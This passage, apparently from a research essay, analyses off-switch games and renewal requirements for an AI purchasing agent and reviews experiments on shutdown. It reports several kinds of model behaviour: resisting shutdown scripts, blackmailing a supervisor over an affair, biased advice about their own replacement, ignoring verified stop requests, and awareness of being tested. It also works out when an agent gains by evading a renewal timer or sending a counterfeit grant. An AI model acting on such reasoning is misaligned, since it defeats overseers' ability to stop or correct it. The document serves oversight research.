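In other respects, the manager has an advantage over voters. Engineers can record everything an agent does, run a copy of it in a simulated week, and check how it behaves when it believes nobody will look. This could keep the detection rate above the level at which honest work is better for the agent. It would be less useful against pandering, which leaves no false statement to detect. To catch pandering, the manager needs to find out how the agent's choices turned out.

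The election research also assumes that defeated officials leave office, so it can help us predict how an agent will try to win renewal, but not whether it will accept a refusal.

### An agent that is unsure what the company wants

An agent can have a better reason to accept a refusal if it isn't sure what its goal should be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed this with the off-switch game, in which a robot wants whatever a human wants but does not know exactly what that is. The robot can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

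Suppose the purchasing agent is an agent of this kind, and wants to benefit the company instead of filling as many orders as possible. It plans to use a cheaper supplier next week. It thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that this would gain the company £10,000 and a 40 per cent chance that it would lose £20,000, perhaps because customers expect the old supplier's oak. The manager knows which is true. In thousands of pounds, the agent's options are worth:

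- running regardless: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2
- stopping: 0
- waiting for the manager's decision: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The agent does best by waiting, because the manager will stop the plan only if it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

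They modelled an off switch, but a renewal decision can work the same way: granting renewal allows next week's plan, and refusing it stops the plan. The agent still cares about the decision, but it wants the manager to decide correctly rather than always grant renewal. If a misleading report led the manager to approve half of all bad plans, waiting would be worth only 6 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 20 = 2. If the manager approved everything, waiting would be worth −2. The agent therefore has a reason to keep the manager well informed, which the indifferent and neutral agents of earlier sections lacked.

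The result depends on the manager's decision being linked to the plan's quality. If the manager decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth half of −2, and the agent would do better to stop. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the car has a good idea of what to do and the toddler does not.

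For a robot whose beliefs about the plan's value U follow a normal distribution, they express the advantage of waiting as

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here μ is the value the robot expects, σ² is the variance of its beliefs, and π(U) is the chance that the human allows a plan of value U. C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is larger when the robot is less certain and the human's decision responds more to the plan's value. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it just as often but at random.

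Designers can't simply make an agent as uncertain as possible, because it then couldn't choose well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent more uncertain than the evidence justifies is more willing to wait but produces less value, especially when it has many options.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to a series of decisions in which an AI can act or ask and a human can trust or oversee it. The AI asks because of the rewards it learns from, not because of built-in uncertainty about what people want. It learns to ask when the risk is high and to act alone when it is safe. A renewal requirement is less flexible because the agent must ask at the end of every term, whatever the risk.

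### Why a lapse is weaker evidence than a press

Someone who presses a stop button has decided to stop the agent, but a term can lapse because the manager forgot to renew it. Suppose the manager forgets 30 per cent of the time. A manager who disapproves of the plan lets the term run out, so a bad plan always leads to a lapse, and a good plan leads to one 30 per cent of the time.

Suppose the agent is 95 per cent sure that its plan is good. After a lapse, the chance that the plan is good is

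(0.95 × 0.3) / (0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05) ≈ 85 per cent.

The agent therefore expects about 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 20 = 5.5 from continuing to run, if it can get past the timer. If a manager who knows that the plan is bad deliberately stops it, it expects −20 from continuing, so it would obey the button but have a reason to ignore the lapse.

The agent would also have a reason to bypass the renewal requirement in advance. The table extends the off-switch game to a manager who forgets to act 30 per cent of the time under either rule. When the manager forgets, a stop button allows some bad plans to go ahead, while a renewal requirement stops some good ones.

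| How sure the agent is that the plan is good | Run regardless | Wait, with a stop button | Wait, with a renewal requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.2 | 6.7 |

The less certain agent does best by waiting under both rules, and does slightly better with renewal. The confident agent would leave a stop button alone but would gain by evading the renewal requirement. In the formula, forgetting makes the decision depend less on the plan's quality and makes random overruling more common.

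If the manager always sent an explicit refusal instead of staying silent, a refusal would be as informative as a press. But the agent would then learn nothing about the plan from a lapse, and it would expect 8.5 from continuing to run. It would be better to make lapses rarer. An agent that is 95 per cent sure would accept a lapse if the manager forgot less than about 10 per cent of the time.

The agent might help by reminding the manager to decide. If a reminder ensured that the manager decided, waiting would be worth 9.5, compared with 8.5 for evading the requirement. The agent would prefer to send the reminder as long as doing so lost the company less than £1,000. Automatic renewal would also prevent lapses, but the grant would then provide no information about whether the plan was good.

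### When the agent expects the manager to be wrong

A manager who never forgets may still make mistakes. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that even a few mistakes may lead a confident agent to act without asking. In his example, an AI assistant considers booking a hotel for Alice. It thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so it expects 40 from booking without asking. If Alice always answers correctly, she has a 90 per cent chance of approving the booking, with an average value of 45 when she does, so asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so the assistant expects to do better by not asking once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent.

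The purchasing agent that was only 60 per cent sure would tolerate a much higher error rate from the manager. Waiting for a manager with error rate ε would be worth 6 − 14ε, which is better than stopping as long as the manager is wrong less than 43 per cent of the time. The agent's confidence therefore matters as well as the manager's reliability.

The off-switch game was supposed to keep people safe without requiring designers to specify the agent's goal correctly. But if deference depends on the agent's initial beliefs about what people want, designers have to get those beliefs right instead, which may be just as hard. Neth accepts that a confident agent with good evidence can be rational, from its own point of view, to overrule a mistaken human. Even so, one failure to defer could be irreversible.

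Neth also separates deferring from learning. Under standard assumptions, an assistant that asks Alice but remains free to ignore her never expects to do worse by asking. With an error rate of 2 per cent, though, it would book the hotel whatever she said. A renewal requirement is meant to make the manager's answer binding, so an agent like this would have a reason to ask for the manager's opinion and a reason to disable the timer.

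Even the value of learning depends on how the agent reasons. The standard proof that free information is worth having assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to revise its beliefs by the rules of probability. An agent that gives special weight to the worst case may avoid information because it could be misleading. Exact revision also requires too much computation in general, so a realistic agent would have to allow for its own errors and could sometimes do better by refusing free information.

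### When each side knows something the other does not

The manager may know what the company wants but not what the agent has learned about suppliers. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) show in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that such a gap in knowledge can make it best for an AI to act without asking, even when the human is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

In their example, an AI helps someone delete files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows which version the deletion program suits. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the program has these values:

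| | Program suits 1.0 | Program suits 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, the person should say no on version 1.0, where running the program is worth −1 on average, and yes on version 2.0, where it is worth 2, for an expected value of 1. The expected value can rise to 1.75 if the AI runs the program for version 1.0 without asking and asks only about the other program. The person can then infer from being asked which program the AI has.

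If the AI can tell the person everything it knows, it loses nothing by always asking. The purchasing agent can do this at Friday's review if the manager has time to take in the details. But a partial improvement in what the person knows can make the AI ask less often. In a second version of the example, when the person knows only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the AI to ask every time. When the person knows the full number, the best plan is for the AI to ask less often, and the plan's expected value rises from 1 to 1.33.

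Asking less does no harm in these games because the AI shares the person's aims. It becomes dangerous if the designers are wrong about the AI's aims, which is the situation a renewal requirement is supposed to guard against. Garber and colleagues also prove that an AI never needs to ask if it knows everything the human knows, so the argument for waiting may weaken as agents become better informed.

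### Learning enough to stop listening

An agent that faces repeated renewals also learns what its manager wants, so it gains less from waiting for the manager's decision. If those decisions are always correct, waiting is better than the next best option by 6 when the agent is 60 per cent sure that its plan is good, by 1 when it is 95 per cent sure, and by 0.2 when it is 99 per cent sure. At 99 per cent, the agent would have a reason to evade the renewal requirement if the manager forgot to renew on more than about one Friday in fifty.

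The agent might not wait for the manager to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with other sources of information could disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and then decide what to do. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes how Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, turned this into a general objection. Suppose an AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour but doesn't know that colour. It would do better to learn the colour and then make the paperclips than to let anyone turn it off.

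In this example, the AI is uncertain about a detail, but its whole conception of what people want is mistaken. Soares and colleagues had raised a similar worry about an agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants worked better, but would still resist people who wanted it to stop drugging them. Stuart Russell, one of the off-switch game's designers, replied to Yudkowsky that an AI that starts with broad uncertainty and narrows it gradually would still let people switch it off. This is plausible if the possibilities the agent initially considers include what people actually want. Otherwise, it will not learn that its goal is wrong, however many refusals it receives.

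### Requests as warnings

Because decisions carry information, an agent may also take a request to stop as a sign that something is wrong, as in Thorstad's example of the dog. It might then prefer to stop even if it had no objection to interfering with buttons, especially if the person can express how worried they are.

The strength of this effect depends on how reliable the person is and how much is at stake. Suppose the manager asks the agent to stop in 95 per cent of cases where the plan is bad and 5 per cent of cases where it is good. A request would reduce the agent's confidence that the plan is good from 95 to 50 per cent, and its expected payoff from running on would be −5. It would therefore stop, although it would have run on after a lapse. But an agent that began 99 per cent sure would still be 84 per cent sure after the request, and would expect to gain about 5 by ignoring it.

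An agent needs less evidence to stop when a bad plan would do more damage. If a bad plan would lose the company £100,000 instead of £20,000, the agent that is 99 per cent sure would also obey the request, and the agent that is 95 per cent sure would stop even after a lapse. This supports Thorstad's view that an agent is more likely to accept shutdown when the alternative might be a catastrophe, provided it counts the catastrophe as a loss.

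A request would not work this way on the original purchasing agent, whose only goal is to fill orders. It could understand that the manager is alarmed, but that would change its estimate of whether the manager will renew it, not its view of what is worth doing. For an agent that does want to benefit the company, a refusal that explains what has gone wrong is more useful than a refusal alone. The manager can give that explanation on Friday, or earlier if something looks wrong, whereas a lapse gives the agent no explanation.

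## How language models have behaved when facing shutdown or replacement

Experiments have tested whether language models act on the incentive to avoid shutdown. Some test whether a model interferes with the mechanism that would stop it, and others test whether it pressures the person deciding whether to stop it. Such pressure matters more for renewal, because an agent whose term is ending needs someone to approve its renewal.

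### Interfering with a shutdown script

In an experiment that Thorstad considers the most comprehensive of its kind, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) asked thirteen leading models to solve a series of maths problems. The models used the same command to fetch each new problem. Partway through, they were told that the next use of the command would run a script that deactivated them. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

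Telling the models to allow the shutdown greatly reduced resistance in GPT-5, to 0 per cent, and in o3, to 2 per cent, but Grok 4's resistance fell only to 72 per cent. It was still 67 per cent when the instruction explained that shutdown mattered even if it interrupted the task, and fell to 2 per cent only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

Thorstad also cites a 2025 follow-up in which Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind removed the resistance. In their version, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted shutdown by immediately fetching the next problem in only 7 per cent of 1,000 runs. That figure overstates its resistance, because any other action, including trying to save its answers, counted as a failure to comply. When told in advance to allow a shutdown, the model complied 84 per cent of the time. It complied every time when told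 that shutdown took precedence over the problems and that it should keep fetching them, even when also told that a newer model would replace it. The same instructions worked for o3 and o4-mini.

Ambiguity therefore explains much of the original behaviour. The models had instructions to finish the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. In the original version, a third of the runs where Gemini failed to comply included written reasoning about whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

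These results are evidence against a strong drive to survive in those models, but weaker evidence against the incentive argument, which does not depend on such a drive. Researchers on both sides agree that the models resisted largely to finish the task, which is the same reason the purchasing agent has. The clearer instructions made premise 4 false because obeying the user then outweighed finishing the problems. But a company can only write instructions for conflicts it foresees, and an instruction to let the server stop the agent on Friday would not cover how the agent writes Thursday's report.

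Rajamanoharan and Nanda also asked for shutdown after the models had submitted their answers, and all three complied every time. A company could apply this by ending each term when a batch of orders is complete, but an agent that also cared about the next batch would still have an incentive to avoid shutdown.

### Pressure on the person who decides

In an experiment for Anthropic, Aengus Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 4 access to fictional emails. As Thorstad describes it, the model could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. This is closer to renewal than the maths test is, because the model tried to get a favourable decision from the person with the power to make it.

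Lynch and colleagues also tested whether this depended on the goal they had given the models. Most of the models still resorted to blackmail when they had no stated goal and the only conflict with the company was the plan to replace them. They did so even though company emails described the replacement as having the same priorities. Some models immediately cited self-preservation in their reasoning. Others reasoned that shutting them down must be a mistake because they had served the company well, or doubted the emails' description of the replacement. Lynch and colleagues suspected a mixture of causes.

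Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested how much models' statements about self-preservation affected their decisions to blackmail. For each of four open models, they took 20 chains of written reasoning that had ended in blackmail. At every sentence, they had the model generate 100 new continuations, then compared the outcomes with and without that sentence's content. Removing statements about self-preservation had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail. These statements were also the easiest kind to remove, since the models stopped returning to them after about one to four attempts. Sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect on the outcome.

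Macar and colleagues conclude that the models were rationalising a choice that came from noticing their leverage over the supervisor and planning how to use it. This makes it less likely that a wish to survive drove the blackmail, but doesn't rule it out. In another experiment in the same paper, a hint about the answer to a question steered a model's reasoning without appearing in it, so an unstated preference for continuing might also affect a plan. Either way, the furniture maker can keep the manager's private email out of the purchasing agent's reach as a precaution.

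### Advice about one's own replacement

An agent can also sway a renewal decision when its manager asks for its opinion. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) showed 23 models the test scores of a deployed system and a slightly better candidate to replace it, then asked whether to make the change. Each model judged 1,000 such cases twice, once as the deployed system and once as the candidate. A model's *self-preservation rate* is the share of cases in which it recommended keeping the deployed system when playing that system, but recommended replacing it when playing the candidate.

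Thirteen of the 23 models showed the bias at rates above 40 per cent. GPT-5.2 scored 61 per cent and a fast version of Grok 4 scored 78 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3.5 per cent. Models with high rates often invented switching costs and operational risks when they played the deployed system, then dismissed them when they played the candidate. They did this most when the candidate was better by less than two percentage points, which is when a manager would most need sound advice. Migliarini and colleagues also tested six models with a deployed system known to produce more malicious or vulnerable code. The bias persisted in all six, at rates between 31 and 78 per cent.

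Role-play could explain some of this. A model cast as the deployed system may argue for that system as a lawyer would, without any preference of its own. Migliarini and colleagues also had models judge the cases as outsiders, and these verdicts tended to match the ones the models gave as candidates. In the most biased models, therefore, the deployed role distorted the advice. But the comparison cannot show whether the distortion came from a preference for continuing or from role-play, and the manager would get bad advice either way.

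Instructions helped here too, though less completely than in the maths test. Telling the model to accept replacement cut the rate from 77 to 32 per cent in one version of Qwen3-30B, and from 33 to 3 per cent in a version trained to reason at length.

A low rate of resisting replacement does not guarantee good advice. When Migliarini and colleagues used real models' published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly any rival, including some with lower scores. A company that followed its advice might decline to renew a good agent.

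### What models say about continuing

Some evidence that models prefer to continue running comes from what they write about their own retirement. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (2026), Fiora Starlight reports that older Claude models are strongly averse to being retired and that newer ones are significantly less so. Starlight doubts this is good news and suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company that makes them.

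It is easy to train a model to make statements against shutdown, so such statements are a poor guide to what it would do. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on examples that treat their continued operation as worth preserving. In conversation, they argued against shutdown by citing unfinished work and what they had learned about their users. A judge gave one of these conversations 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, although the model neither refused anything nor deceived anyone. A purchasing agent that made the same case to its manager would be openly lobbying for renewal, and the manager could check its claims.

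### Shutdown requests in 2026

Thorstad warns against drawing broad conclusions from the maths test. It was one study of one task, nothing seriously harmful depended on the outcome, and one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions. Rajamanoharan and Nanda had also shown that the results depended heavily on the wording.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) answer part of this criticism by covering far more situations. They took records of AI agents at work, inserted a request to stop, and asked a model to respond. They tested seven models on software repairs, tasks in a computer terminal, and recorded sessions with real developers. They used six kinds of request, with reasons such as a production emergency or a cancelled task, and inserted each at ten points, for a total of 63,000 responses.

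A model that receives such a request has to consider whether somebody might have planted it, so Biyani and colleagues let the models check a digital signature. They also ran a smaller test without the signature check, and another in which they hid unauthorised requests, which a model should ignore, in files and query results that the models read during their work.

| Model | Did not comply, terminal tasks with a signature check | Did not comply, terminal tasks without one | Did not comply, developer sessions with a signature check | Stopped by a hidden request |
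|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 6.1% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 1.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 1.8% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 0% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 0% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0% | 23.0% | 0% | 1 of 32 |

These rates are far below the 88 to 95 per cent in the maths test. The successors of GPT-5 and Grok 4 almost always stopped when they could verify the request, which suggests improvement. But the tests used different tasks, shutdown announcements and definitions of resistance, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

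A low rate of non-compliance isn't always a good sign, as the last column shows. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually obeyed a genuine request, but it also stopped for 26 of the 32 hidden ones. A renewal requirement avoids some of this difficulty because the server enforces the end of the term, so the agent does not have to decide whether a message is genuine. The server needs to check only the grants.

Some models did not comply with a shutdown request even after verifying its signature. In the developer sessions, 61 per cent of noncompliant responses came after the model had verified the request. Kimi K3 confirmed one scheduled shutdown, then tried to postpone it because it had finished a repair but not yet submitted it. The most common stated reason for continuing in these sessions was that the task took priority. On the terminal tasks, it was that the request seemed suspicious. On the software repairs,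 about half the responses gave no reason.

Some models also treated an order to stop as a deadline. When a warning told Kimi K3 that it had nearly used up its computing budget and must stop at once, it hurried to apply a repair instead. Without the signature check, models disobeyed this warning more often than any other request, 21 per cent of the time on the software repairs and 31 per cent on the terminal tasks. An agent whose term is about to expire might similarly rush through its remaining orders. That would not break the rules of a renewal requirement, but the company might not want a timber contract rushed through on Friday afternoon.

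### Awareness of being tested

Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate the probability that each record came from an evaluation. After the shutdown exchange, the estimates averaged 0.95 for the software repairs, 0.98 for the terminal tasks and 0.79 for the developer sessions. Records of real use in a separate collection averaged 0.81, so the developer sessions looked about as natural as real use. Four models complied every time in those sessions, which is some reassurance, but the outside models' estimates do not show what the tested models themselves recognised.

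Laboratories report that their models increasingly notice when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a figure from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the document in which Anthropic reports its safety tests. In 43 per cent of the records from an automated audit, the model's internal activity suggested that it believed it was being tested and that this affected something it did. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 per cent. cheema objects that the card gives little indication of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

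Other system cards show a similar pattern in conduct generally, rather than at shutdown specifically. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 took fewer risky actions on its own initiative than the model before it, but mentioned being tested significantly more often. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and showed more signs of recognising them as tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. Later in 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from very low to low, after incidents in cybersecurity tests made the company less certain.

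A model's belief that it is being tested can distort results in either direction. The model might accept shutdown because it expects to be graded, or resist because it takes the shutdown message for a puzzle, as Gemini sometimes did. When Migliarini and colleagues told models they were being evaluated, the self-preservation rate of the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B fell from 33 to 20 per cent. But that rate had already varied by about 15 points between runs, and the other version's rate rose slightly.

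A model may also behave well because it expects its conduct to affect its training. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 described resisting shutdown as a "pattern that must NOT be reinforced". This motive is reassuring, but it might not apply to a purchasing agent that believes its training is over.

### An experiment that varies the default

None of these experiments compares a stop button with a renewal requirement, and neither do Su's office tasks or Holtman's simulated factory. Biyani and colleagues also point out that their test starts when the request to stop arrives. An agent that manipulated its operator into never making that request would score as fully compliant, even though manipulating the operator is the conduct that a renewal requirement encourages most.

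A direct test would give a model the same week of purchasing under both rules, followed by a second week that actually took place and counted towards its goal. If the model did not try to influence the decision, its chance of reaching the second week would have to be the same under both rules, say 60 per cent, because otherwise a difference in its conduct might reflect only the odds. The model would need both honest and dishonest ways to influence the decision, and the researchers would record each separately.

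| What the model might do | What the incentive argument predicts |
|---|---|
| Work more carefully, or openly ask for more time | Similar under both rules if the overseer pays equal attention |
| Leave late deliveries out of its report | Similar under both rules if the overseer pays equal attention |
| Make the overseer unreachable | More common with a stop button |
| Send a counterfeit grant | More common with a renewal requirement |

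It is important to record persuasion and deceit separately because a single score can combine them. The scale in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) gives 5 to 7 points for openly arguing against shutdown and 8 to 10 for stronger resistance, which may include deception. An average of 6 could mean that every model argued openly, or that half did nothing and the rest were deceptive. Macar and colleagues used categories that would work better because they distinguish a professional appeal from deception, veiled threats and blackmail.

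Extra conditions would help separate the explanations. If the model lied just as often when the decision concerned another agent, role-play or a general habit of advocacy would be more likely than a preference for continuing. If it stopped lying when its goal ended on Friday, it had probably been lying to fill next week's orders. Another condition could explicitly tell the model not to influence the decision dishonestly, to test whether instructions work as well against manipulation as they did against tampering with a script. The same set-up could test models trained with DReST, whose choices about shutdown have so far been hypothetical.

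The researchers would need many runs, because dishonesty may be rare. If a model deceived its overseer in 4 per cent of runs under one rule and 8 per cent under the other, they would need about 550 runs under each rule for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level. For rates of 1 and 2 per cent, they would need about 2,300 under each. Simulating a fortnight takes much more computing than generating a single response to a shutdown request, but the researchers could reduce this by shortening the term to a few hours of work.
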